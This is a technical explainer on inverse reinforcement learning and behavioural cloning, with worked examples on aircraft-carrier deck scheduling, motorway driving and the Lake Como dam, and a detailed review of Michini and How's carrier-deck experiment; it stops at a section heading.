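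Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts and compared it with maximum entropy IRL, a standard method that looks for the reward under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, so nobody knew the best route from every square. The score below is how much the truly optimal policy appears to lose under the learned reward, so lower is better.

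| Demonstrators | New method | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The standard method barely improved because it tends to reward whatever people do often, and most of these people missed most of the shortcuts. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and the researchers trained a language model to score the answers. With the new method, the model scored a perfect answer higher than a slightly flawed one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

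The drawback is that someone has to choose the limits. If the true weight were 1,000, handler B's decision would lose four minutes, and our limit of two minutes would wrongly rule out that weight. Very generous limits rule out almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild limits and tightening them while checking performance, but acknowledge that better ways of choosing them are needed.

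### Experts who want different things

Kim and colleagues assume that all experts share one true reward function and fail to maximize it in different ways. But two experts might disagree about how bad a crash is, and then no single weight on crashes would be right for both.

The motorway study handles this by grouping drivers who appear to share a reward function. The software starts with a guess at the groups, fits a reward function to each, uses those functions to update the groups, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The reward functions have three features: failing to use a free lane on the right, changing lanes, and being close behind another vehicle.

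With the ten drivers sorted into four groups, one group of three kept right and overtook slow vehicles, while a group of five rarely used the right-hand lane and concentrated on speed. The other two drivers each had their own group. One kept right but was slow to change lanes, and the other moved right at every opportunity. A policy trained by behavioural cloning to copy one driver often failed to predict what another would do, even when the two were in the same group and seemed to have the same priorities.

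Grouping lets an engineer leave out drivers whose priorities look unsafe. It requires a log that records who made each decision, and carrier crews or hospital staff may not welcome that. Someone must also choose the number of groups, and each group has fewer records than the full log. A navy must still decide whose priorities its planner should follow.

### Priorities that change

One person's priorities can change too. Likmeta and colleagues studied the dam on Lake Como in northern Italy, where an operator decides how much water to release each day. Farmers downstream want the lake to store snowmelt for summer, but a full lake is more likely to flood the city of Como, which stands at the lowest point of the shore.

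The team's 2021 study used daily records from 1946 to 2010. The software tried the possible ways of dividing the 65 years into consecutive periods and chose the division whose separate reward functions best explained the releases. This requires a fit for every possible period, or about 2,000 in all. The weights in each row add up to 1:

| Years | Avoiding floods | Meeting demand for water | Avoiding drought |
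|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2010, as one period | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.06 for demand and drought together | |
| 2003–2010 | about 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The single set of weights in the first row doesn't describe any of the later periods. The changes fit the lake's history, which includes its highest recorded flood in 1987 and extreme droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006.

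This story is uncertain. The data suggested four or five periods, and the researchers chose five because that version was easiest to interpret. They could not explain why the concern with floods began in 1989 rather than 1988. They also warn that features are often badly chosen when nearly all the weight falls on one of them, and 0.94 is close to that. The zero probably reflects dry years that gave the operator few chances to show concern about floods, rather than a loss of that concern in 2003.

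Still, inverse reinforcement learning can produce useful models. Giuliani and Castelletti (2024), in *Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search for Modeling Multipurpose Water Reservoir Systems*, inferred how a lake's operator traded off floods against water supply and used the result to compute a policy that closely reproduced the observed operation. Priorities can also change during a single demonstration, as when a carrier handler starts to hurry because a deadline is near. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* describes a method that allows several reward functions within one demonstration and learns when the expert switches between them.

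An engineer who finds a change can train the planner on recent records only. For Lake Como, that would mean using just eight of the 65 years of records, and the resulting planner seems to give no weight to avoiding floods.

### Emergencies that never happened

Some situations are missing from the records because they are rare. If an emergency occurs once in 1,000 missions, a log of 500 missions has about a 61% chance of containing no example.

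Records of ordinary days may not be enough to determine what to do in an emergency either. A handler who always refuels on ordinary days has a weight above 556, which could be 600 or 100,000. If refuelling in an emergency takes an extra 30 minutes and lowers the crash risk by one percentage point, it is worthwhile only if the weight is above 3,000. The handler should therefore skip refuelling if the weight is 600 and refuel if it is 100,000, but both weights fit every ordinary day in the log.

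Repeating rare examples can help if the log contains some. In the motorway study, most recorded actions were to stay in lane, so the researchers sampled the lane changes more often. If an emergency isn't in the log, engineers can stage it in a simulator and record what experts do. But somebody has to think of each emergency first, and people may take risks in a simulator that they wouldn't take with a real aircraft.

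Engineers can also run the learned planner in a simulator and ask an expert to correct it. Jarrett and colleagues mention interactive experts as one way to make behavioural cloning work in new situations. Corrections help because a planner's mistakes can lead to situations that experts avoid, such as a deck full of aircraft with nowhere to move them, so the experts' records rarely show how to recover. Corrections take experts' time, and they may be less independent than the original records because an operator who sees a tolerable suggestion may accept it rather than work out a better one.

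## Inferring the reward from the records

Once an engineer has usable records, an algorithm must turn the decisions in them into reward weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe one of the best-known ways to do this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example was driving, which both could do competently but neither felt able to specify a reward function for.

### Matching feature expectations

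If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then all that matters about a policy is how much of each feature it accumulates. The feature expectations of a policy π are its average discounted totals:

µ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

A policy's feature expectations, µ(π), are a list with one number for each feature, and the policy's expected return is w·µ(π), where w is the list of feature weights. A planner with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator therefore has the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

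The algorithm searches for such a planner:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, µ_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy to start with and calculate its feature expectations.
3. Guess the weights. Choose the w, of length at most 1, for which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, t.
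4. If t is no more than a small tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), calculate its feature expectations, add it to the list, and go back to step 3.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the guessed reward to a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. Step 3 finds weights that separate the demonstrator from the policies on the list, and step 5 looks for a policy that a classifier with these weights would label as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always ends and that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

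The algorithm produces a list of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or the software can draw one at random at the start of each mission, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to µ_E.

We can work the refuelling example by hand. The two features are minutes and crash risk, so always refuelling gives (50, 0.001) and always skipping gives (45, 0.01). Suppose the handler refuels in nine out of ten records, which gives (49.5, 0.0019). We start with the policy that always skips. The handler takes more time and runs less risk than this policy, so the algorithm guesses a reward that favours extra minutes and penalises crashes. The best policy for that reward always refuels. A mixture that always refuels with probability 0.9 and always skips with probability 0.1 matches the handler's averages exactly, so the algorithm stops.

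The planner now refuels nine times out of ten, as the handler does, but it has learned a reward for wasting time. Abbeel and Ng warn that their method may not recover the true reward, because many rewards can fit the same behaviour. They guarantee only that the planner will perform about as well as the demonstrator.

### Why a small gap means a small loss

The proof is short. Let w* be the demonstrator's true weights, which nobody knows, and suppose the algorithm has found a policy π whose feature expectations are within ε of µ_E. The difference in return is

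|w*·µ_E − w*·µ(π)| = |w*·(µ_E − µ(π))| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖µ_E − µ(π)‖ ≤ ε

The bars ‖ ‖ mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If we multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results, the total is at most the product of their lengths. The second inequality holds because we have scaled the true weights to length at most 1. The argument works for any such weights, so the algorithm doesn't need to know them.

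The scaling matters because an engineer who measures the gap in raw units could stop too early. Two plans that take equally long but differ by 0.9 percentage points in crash risk have feature expectations only 0.009 apart. If a crash is equal to 800 minutes, their rewards differ by 7.2 minutes.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If it isn't quite, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state.
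- The transition probabilities are correct.
- Step 5 finds the best policy. Large problems need approximate solvers, which weaken the guarantee.
- There are enough demonstrations, and they start from the same kinds of situation that the planner will face.

The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. A planner that matches a mediocre handler performs about as well as that handler, but isn't guaranteed to do better.

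Abbeel and Ng also calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, each between 0 and 1, the planner's return will be within ε of the demonstrator's with probability 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With γ = 0.98, the return can't exceed 50. For ten features, 95% confidence and a shortfall of no more than 5, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policies visibly imitated every style. One style was to hit as many other cars as possible, and for it the algorithm learned a positive weight on collisions. The researchers chose the final policies by inspection, so the result depended partly on human judgment.

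### Making the demonstrated plan win

A random mixture of policies would be awkward on a carrier deck, where a handler might see a cautious plan on one mission and a hurried one on the next for no apparent reason. Later methods infer a single reward function instead.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for weights under which each demonstrated plan beats every alternative, and beats very different alternatives by more. In slightly simplified form, their method minimises

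½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to

w·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·f(y) + L(y, yᵢ) for every possible plan y

Here yᵢ is the i-th demonstrated plan and f(y) is the list of feature totals for plan y. L measures how much y differs from the demonstration, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which a demonstration falls short of the required margin over other plans, and C sets the penalty for this shortfall.

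This method includes very little about how people choose. It penalizes any case where the demonstrated plan is not the best one, but it gives no probability that a person would choose one plan over another. It takes a moderate amount of computation, because each update of the weights requires solving one planning problem per demonstration. Any fast planner will do, including A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. From different example paths, the method learned to keep a robot on the road in one case and out of sight in the other.

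The method works poorly when no reward makes the demonstrations clearly better than the alternatives. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that this often happens because people are inconsistent or can see something the planner's model leaves out.

### Putting a probability on each reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each recorded decision as evidence about the reward. They assume that a person in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to

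exp(αQ*(s, a, R))

where Q* is the expected return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The number α, often called the rationality parameter, represents confidence in the person's ability to choose well. With α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the person almost always picks the best one.

The engineer also supplies a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any records. Bayes' rule combines the two:

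P(R | records) ∝ P(records | R) × P(R)

The result is a distribution of reward functions, so it shows how uncertain the estimate is. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an engineer can minimise the expected loss by averaging the reward functions and using the best policy for the average.

The calculation takes a lot of computation. Their algorithm explores the space of possible rewards by making small random changes. After each change, it checks whether the current best policy is still the best, and partly re-solves the planning problem if it isn't. It then keeps or rejects the change based on how well the new reward fits the records and the prior. In the case they analyse, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Their experiments had at most 1,000 states, whereas the five-aircraft deck has about 500 billion. Learning a few feature weights rather than a reward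 for each state makes the search much smaller, but the algorithm must still solve the planning problem.

### Matching features and assuming nothing else

Ziebart and colleagues went back to Abbeel and Ng's idea and tried to remove its ambiguity. Many mixtures of plans can match the demonstrator's features, and most of them favour some plans over others for no reason found in the records. Maximum entropy IRL picks the distribution that matches the features and is otherwise as evenly spread as possible. (Entropy measures the spread.) When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a complete path is then

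P(path) ∝ exp(w·f(path))

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the probability of the demonstrated paths. Each update depends on a simple difference:

demonstrators' average features − features the model expects

If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. The updates stop when predicted and observed use match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too. At each update, the algorithm calculates the predicted use by sweeping backwards through the states to find how likely each action is, then forwards to find how often people would visit each state. If actions have random outcomes, as on a carrier deck, this simple form is an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on people's behaviour.

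Maximum entropy IRL differs from Ramachandran and Amir's model when routes share roads. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them start along the same road. A model that assigns probabilities to one action at a time gives half the probability to each starting road, so the two routes that share a road get 25% each and the third gets 50%. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third.

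Ziebart and colleagues tested the methods on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as the type of road and the number of left turns. On trips held back for testing, the route predicted by maximum entropy IRL covered an average of 78.8% of the distance the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for the action-by-action model, 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The learning methods therefore differed by at most 3.5 percentage points.

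### Nine refuellings in ten

With the handler who refuels in nine records out of ten, we can see how much the estimate depends on the assumed noise. To rule out a reward for wasting time, we fix the value of a minute at −1 point, as in the original example. Refuelling then beats skipping by 0.009w − 5 points. In the exponential model, the probability of refuelling is the logistic function of this advantage:

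P(refuel) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(0.009w − 5)))

Setting this to 0.9 gives α(0.009w − 5) = ln 9, or about 2.197, and so

w = (5 + 2.197/α) / 0.009

The value of w is about 800 if α = 1 and about 1,044 if α = 0.5. If we assume the handler's choices are noisier, refuelling must have a larger advantage to explain such a consistent preference.

The last two columns of the table show what a planner would recommend on an ordinary day, when refuelling takes five extra minutes, and on a day when a fault slows the pumps and refuelling takes eight extra minutes.

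| Assumed α | Inferred w | Five extra minutes | Eight extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,044 | Refuel | Refuel |
| 1 | 800 | Refuel | Skip |
| 2 | 678 | Refuel | Skip |
| 10 | 580 | Refuel | Skip |

Every row fits the ordinary records perfectly. But on the slow day refuelling is worthwhile only if w is above 889, so the recommendation depends on the noise level the engineer assumed.

The other methods make similar assumptions less visibly. Maximum entropy IRL has no separate α, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling α, but α matters again once someone fixes the value of a minute. Maximum margin planning, with a margin of one minute and a negligible penalty on large weights, gives w = 667. It would give the same answer if the handler had refuelled in six records out of ten, because it ignores the size of the majority.

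A Bayesian estimate at least shows some of the uncertainty. Suppose w can only be 600, 800 or 1,000, each equally likely beforehand, and α = 1. After the ten records, the probabilities of these values are about 7%, 67% and 26%, and the average weight is 839. The prior matters even more if the handler refuels all ten times. Every increase in w then makes the records more probable, so the estimate grows without bound unless a prior or some other limit constrains it.

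It also isn't obvious what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists use the same formula but assume that people always choose what is best for them and see things the observer doesn't. In that case, the tenth record might be a sensible response to something missing from the log rather than a lapse.

More varied records would help. On a slow day, α = 1 with w = 800 predicts that the handler will refuel about 31% of the time, while α = 0.5 with w = 1,044 predicts about 67%. A few dozen decisions from such days would probably distinguish the two pairs of values, provided the handler's priorities and consistency stayed the same. If the records include no slow days, the engineer can at least try several values of α and check whether the recommended plans change.

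### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning avoids most of this work by copying the demonstrator's actions. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), cloning is computationally efficient and requires no knowledge of how the environment behaves. IRL typically has to solve the planning problem repeatedly as it adjusts the reward. Rawat and Rust note that even one pass of a standard solver requires computation proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

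The traditional objection to cloning is that its errors compound. One mistake can lead to a situation missing from the records, where the copy is more likely to make another. Suppose a cloned deck policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and in the worst case everything after its first mistake is worthless. It then loses about 11 steps on average in a 50-step plan and about 37, more than three times as many, in a 100-step plan.

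Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the standard bound. Up to a constant, the loss is at most

R × H × (error rate per step)

where H is the number of steps and R is the largest possible total reward. If each step can earn one point, R equals H, so the loss can grow with the square of the plan's length.

Foster and colleagues then show that cloning can do much better. They train the copy to give high probability to the expert's actions, the way most modern classifiers are trained, and use one rule for all time steps. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the number of demonstrations required grows only in proportion to the plan's length. Algorithms that can also question the expert during training can't improve on this without further assumptions. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy lost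 no larger a share of the possible reward on longer tasks.

These results hold only if the set of policies the software can learn includes the expert's. The squared growth can return when the expert's choices are partly random, as our handler's seem to be. The study also compares cloning with interactive imitation rather than with IRL, but it still weakens the claim that cloning must fail on long plans.

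### Does learning the reward save data?

On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, Abbeel and Ng reported that their reward-learning algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than three simple methods of copying the expert's actions. However, those methods were weak baselines. One repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and moved at random everywhere else, and the other two used a single rule for each block of 256 squares. A modern neural network trained to copy actions would probably generalise better.

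The gap between IRL and cloning is smaller in newer theory. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the difference between the learned behaviour and the demonstrator's shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of demonstrations. Doubling the records therefore roughly halves the error. This result holds when each action has only one possible outcome and the model can represent the demonstrator exactly. Earlier work had found the same rate for cloning with d features.

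The better choice then depends on whether the demonstrator's goals or actions are simpler to describe. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour favour IRL when a few features explain the behaviour but the policy is hard to write as a formula. For example, "Don't let anyone run out of fuel" is a simple goal that produces complicated schedules. They favour cloning when the policy is simple and no available reward would produce it. A crew that always launches aircraft in the order they are parked, out of habit, is easy to copy but hard to explain with features for time and fuel.

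Their paper is purely theoretical, and they say experiments are needed to show how far it applies in practice. Nobody yet knows whether this kind of algorithm can use as little data as possible and still run fast enough when outcomes are random, as they are on a carrier.

In some problems, cloning is the wrong goal. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes a setting in which no method can copy the demonstrator, yet a learner can still earn as much reward as the demonstrator does. Something similar could happen on the deck if a handler chooses arbitrarily among several equally good parking spots. A planner couldn't learn to predict the handler's choice from any amount of data, but it would only need to find a good spot.

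However, learning a reward doesn't make up for information missing from the log. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that cloning can match the expert's performance when no unrecorded factor influences both the decisions and the outcomes. Such factors also cause problems for IRL, as they did with the hospital records.

Cloning is therefore a strong alternative to IRL for a planner that will work under the conditions in its records, and it takes few resources. Anyone who proposes IRL for such a planner should test it against a well-trained cloned policy.

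### When conditions change

The case for IRL is stronger when the planner will face conditions that the records don't cover. On the day of the slow pumps, an engineer can change the refuelling time in the model, keep the learned reward and plan again. A cloned policy has no model to change, so it will go on refuelling nine times out of ten unless its training data included pump speeds and enough slow days to learn from.

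*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states more exactly when an engineer needs the exact reward. If the transition probabilities and discount factor stay fixed, cloning provides enough information to compare any two policies, because many different rewards give the same differences in value. The engineer needs the exact reward only to predict what happens when the transition probabilities or discount factor change, or to interpret the reward itself.

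Economists have long inferred people's preferences to predict how they would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so past data couldn't show what a lower tax would do. The researchers estimated what car owners wanted and simulated their choices under other taxes. They predicted that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and cut emissions. The simulation is not evidence that this prediction was right.

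A reward transfers well only if it captures something that stays the same. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward may instead reflect local congestion, the opportunities in one city or sensor faults. For example, if catapult 4 often broke down during the period the records cover and the model left this out, the planner might keep avoiding the catapult after its repair. The reward from the feature-matching example would transfer even worse. It rewarded extra minutes, so slower pumps would increase the reward for refuelling.

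The best test is to hold back some of the conditions as well as some of the records. An engineer could fit the reward to ordinary days, change only the refuelling time in the model, and compare the model's predictions with what handlers did on days when refuelling was slow. If the predictions are poor, the learned reward probably depends on something specific to ordinary days that it should not include.

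### Somebody still chooses the features

All these methods learn how much each feature matters, but in their basic forms a person chooses the features. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment used 15 features, five for the car's position on or off the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. No weights on those features could express a preference for smooth steering. If carrier handlers care about keeping crew members away from jet exhaust and no feature measures this, the algorithm will leave out that preference or attribute its effects to a correlated feature.

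One response is to include more features. Abbeel and Ng note that, in the extreme case, a separate feature for every combination of state and action can represent any reward. But then the records provide no information about situations they don't contain. In the earlier calculation, even going from ten features to twenty raises the sufficient number of demonstrations from about 12,000 to about 27,000. In the grid experiment, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers specified in advance which features mattered. Ziebart and colleagues limit the problem with a fitting method that tends to keep unnecessary weights small.

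Another response is to let the software build features. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) extend maximum margin planning by using simple classification or regression to add features during learning. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* keeps the given features but drops the weighted sum, so the reward can be a curved function of them. For example, it could learn that losing a tenth of a tank of fuel matters little when the tank is full but a great deal when it is nearly empty. With a weighted sum, an engineer would have to anticipate this and add a feature such as "low on fuel".

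Neither method can recover information missing from the log, so people still shape the reward when they decide what to record. Engineers may also want to restrict what the software learns. The method of Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich lets them require, for example, that the penalty for crossing one kind of terrain be at least twice the penalty for another. In the refuelling example, we had to set the penalty for each minute at one point before the estimate of w made sense.

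Several of the checks for hand-written rewards are therefore useful for learned ones too. For example, if w comes out at 800, saving five minutes on every mission is worth one extra crash in 160 missions. If a handler finds that trade absurd, the engineer has good reason to doubt the features, the assumed noise or the records.

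## A carrier deck planner that learned from recorded play

Michini and How carried out the whole procedure on a simulated carrier deck. They recorded someone running the deck in two styles, one safe and one risky, and inferred a reward function from each set of recordings. Then they checked whether a planner using each reward ran the deck in the same style as the recordings it came from. They also wrote a reward by hand for comparison.

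### Twenty-four features

The model of the deck has about 4.4 billion states with four aircraft and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with eight, the two sizes in the experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of 24 features, all of them counts of aircraft:

- six count the aircraft at each fuel level, wherever they are;
- six count only the airborne aircraft at each fuel level;
- one counts aircraft that have run out of fuel in the air, which the study treats as crashed;
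- one counts aircraft that have run out of fuel on deck;
- one counts the priority aircraft in the air;
- nine count the aircraft at each location.

Michini and How admit that choosing features this way isn't systematic, and that only trial and error can show whether they have enough features. They want the reward to encourage launches before the deadline, for example, but no feature measures lateness. A penalty on parked aircraft would encourage early launches in general, but it couldn't distinguish a launch just before the deadline from one just after.

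### Ten games in each style

To collect demonstrations, they turned the model into a computer game. The player clicks on an aircraft, the game highlights where it can go, and the player clicks on one of those places. A bar shows each aircraft's fuel, and the catapults and landing strip sometimes break down. The game runs at ten steps a second and logs the complete state.

The player, who was one of the authors and not a naval officer, recorded ten games in a safe style and ten in a risky style. In the safe style, he refuelled aircraft fully before launch and landed those with the least fuel first, while taking account of priority aircraft. In the risky style, he launched aircraft without refuelling them, landed them as soon as they reached the queue, and paid little attention to priority.

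These recordings avoid most of the problems of real logs. The game ran on the planner's own model, so the learning algorithm had the correct transition probabilities. The log contained everything in that model, and the player had decided on his priorities in advance. Failure under these conditions would have been a bad sign for IRL on a real deck, but success is weaker evidence that it would work there.

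### Solving for four aircraft and for eight

The study ran Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm, in the version from Abbeel's later thesis, for 30 rounds. Each round requires finding the best policy for the current guess at the reward weights.

With four aircraft, value iteration can find that policy. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every state, meaning the expected return from there onwards, and repeatedly updates every entry:

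V_new(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_old(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each sweep of the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.98 about 230 sweeps are enough to remove 99% of it.

With eight aircraft the table would be far too large. Michini and How instead assumed that the value of a state is itself a weighted sum of features, V(s) = v·φ(s), and searched for good weights v with the noisy cross-entropy method:

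1. Draw 1,000 random lists of weights from a normal distribution.
2. Simulate the deck with each list, using it to choose actions, and record the discounted reward.
3. Keep the 100 lists that earned the most.
4. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the 100 lists, and add some extra variance.
5. Repeat until the weights settle, adding less variance as the search goes on.

The extra variance stops the search from settling too early on a poor policy. The method is simple, many computers can share the simulations, and it had done well at Tetris. But it may not find the best policy. A weighted sum is also a crude description of the deck. None of the 24 features records whether the landing strip works, so a value function built from them gives the same value to two decks that differ only in whether the strip works.

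### When the landing strip fails

Every test mission began with half the aircraft parked and half already flying a mission, all with half-full tanks. It ended when every aircraft had either flown and parked or run out of fuel. One aircraft, chosen at random, had priority. In normal conditions, each catapult and the landing strip had a 0.5% chance of failing at each step. A second set of tests raised the landing strip's chance of failing to 1.5%.

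Michini and How compared five ways of running the deck: the policy from the hand-picked reward, the player's safe and risky games, and the policies learned from each style. They simulated 100 missions for each computed policy and used the ten recorded games for each of the player's styles. They measured four things:

- the length of the mission, in steps;
- the total fuel in all the aircraft, averaged over the mission;
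- the number of aircraft that crashed;
- how often the priority aircraft landed first when there was more than one aircraft in the queue.

With four aircraft and normal failure rates, the risky style finished slightly sooner and carried less fuel. It lost slightly more aircraft, but crashes were fairly rare in both styles. When the strip failed more often, the risky style's crash rate rose sharply while the safe style's stayed fairly low. Aircraft that had launched on half a tank ran out of fuel in the queue while the crew repaired the strip.

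With eight aircraft, the same thing happened, and the risky style also lost its time advantage once strip failures were frequent. Skipping fuel had saved a little time in runs without strip failures, but it led to lost aircraft when failures occurred.

The policy learned from the risky games also crashed aircraft when the strip failed. The algorithm was designed to reproduce the player's style, and feature matching does not distinguish bad habits from good ones. By that standard the algorithm succeeded, but the same policy would be disastrous on a ship.

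Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* describes an algorithm that could help. The engineer states in advance whether each feature is good or bad, and the algorithm looks for the policy that does best relative to the demonstrator under the least favourable weights consistent with those signs. Apart from estimation and solver errors, the resulting policy is never worse than the demonstrator's and can be much better. On the deck, an engineer could easily label crashes as bad. An aircraft in the landing queue is harder to label, since it is on its way home but burning fuel. For such a feature, the engineer can leave the sign open by including both the count and its negative.

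### How close the match was

Michini and How also compared the feature expectations of the player and the learned policies. They published three of the 24, all for the normal failure rate. Their table separates parking from refuelling, although the model's list of locations combines the two. The figures appear to be scaled to show roughly the share of the aircraft's time spent in each place, with earlier moments counting more. The last column is the difference as a percentage of the player's figure.

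| Aircraft | Style | Place | Player | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safe | Parked | 0.252 | 0.265 | +5% |
| 4 | Safe | Refuelling | 0.316 | 0.301 | −5% |
| 4 | Safe | Landing queue | 0.092 | 0.136 | +48% |
| 4 | Risky | Parked | 0.243 | 0.231 | −5% |
| 4 | Risky | Refuelling | 0.192 | 0.161 | −16% |
| 4 | Risky | Landing queue | 0.127 | 0.110 | −13% |
| 8 | Safe | Parked | 0.285 | 0.240 | −16% |
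| 8 | Safe | Refuelling | 0.330 | 0.281 | −15% |
| 8 | Safe | Landing queue | 0.129 | 0.087 | −33% |
| 8 | Risky | Parked | 0.192 | 0.215 | +12% |
| 8 | Risky | Refuelling | 0.168 | 0.133 | −21% |
| 8 | Risky | Landing queue | 0.122 | 0.084 | −31% |

According to Michini and How, all three features match closely in the four-aircraft case. That is fair for parking, but the safe policy's aircraft spent 48% more time in the landing queue than the player's did in his safe games (0.136 versus 0.092). The policy's value is closer to the one from his risky games (0.127).

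Taken together, the three features do separate the styles. If we treat them as coordinates and measure the straight-line distance between policies, as in the proof of the feature-matching guarantee, we get:

| Learned policy | Distance from the player's safe games | Distance from the player's risky games |
|---|---|---|
| 4 aircraft, safe | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| 4 aircraft, risky | 0.157 | 0.037 |
| 8 aircraft, safe | 0.079 | 0.128 |
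| 8 aircraft, risky | 0.214 | 0.057 |

Each learned policy is closer to the style it learned from, mainly because of the time spent refuelling. This is probably the study's best numerical evidence that the algorithm picked up a style. The distances between the policies and the styles they learned from are 50–60% larger with eight aircraft than with four.

However, the feature expectations may mostly describe the first tenth of a mission. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, the first 200 steps carry about 98% of the total weight, while a four-aircraft mission lasts well over 2,000 steps. This assumes the software applied the discount at every recorded step, as the formula in the paper implies.

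A crash 1,000 steps away would then count for about two billionths as much as an immediate one. The safe policy would refuel only if some other reward favored it, such as one for having full tanks. Michini and How didn't publish the learned weights, so readers can't check whether there was such a reward. The four mission measures are useful here because they cover the whole mission.

### Why the match was worse with eight aircraft

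Michini and How suspect the approximate solver. Suppose the learning algorithm finds exactly the right weights, but the solver returns a poor policy for them. The policy's features won't match the player's, so the algorithm will reject those weights and try others.

Abbeel and Ng wrote that approximate solvers cause "no special difficulties" for their method. Syed and Schapire show that if the solver's policy is always within some amount of the best possible return, that amount is added to the error in the guarantee. For example, a solver that falls short by up to 5, out of a possible 50, would weaken the guarantee by 5. But the noisy cross-entropy method comes with no such limit, so we can't use the theory to work out how much error it added here.

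Michini later tested another approximate solver in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013). He ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on simulated grids with full value iteration and with real-time dynamic programming. The second method starts with the states in the demonstration and their neighbours, solves the problem for those states only, simulates the resulting policy, and adds any new states it reaches. It repeats this until a simulation adds no new states. On grids of more than about 1,000 states, it was roughly ten times faster than full value iteration, and the learned policies disagreed with the demonstrator only slightly more often.

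So IRL can still work with an approximate solver. But the largest grid had a million states, and finding a route across a grid is much simpler than coordinating eight aircraft, so the result doesn't show that the solver used for the carrier deck was good enough.

Another possible explanation is that ten games may be too few. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* found that the quality of a learned policy is highly sensitive to errors in the demonstrator's estimated feature counts. For 24 features, Abbeel and Ng's worst-case formula gives about 33,000 demonstrations at the settings used earlier. That figure is very conservative, but breakdowns are random, and ten games with unusually many or few breakdowns could produce averages that no policy would reach over 100 missions.

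Another possibility is that the player couldn't keep up. At ten steps a second, a one-second pause leaves an aircraft in the queue for ten extra steps, and a person can click on only one aircraft at a time. With eight aircraft, both learned policies spent about a third less time in the queue than the player did, which is what we'd expect if he was slow to give orders. Michini and How suggest that the heavier workload explains why his safe games had slightly more crashes with eight aircraft.

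Michini and How could have helped distinguish between these explanations fairly easily by repeating the four-aircraft test on the same recordings with the noisy cross-entropy method. If the match had become worse, the solver would have been the cause. They left the question for future work.

### Does the study favour learning?

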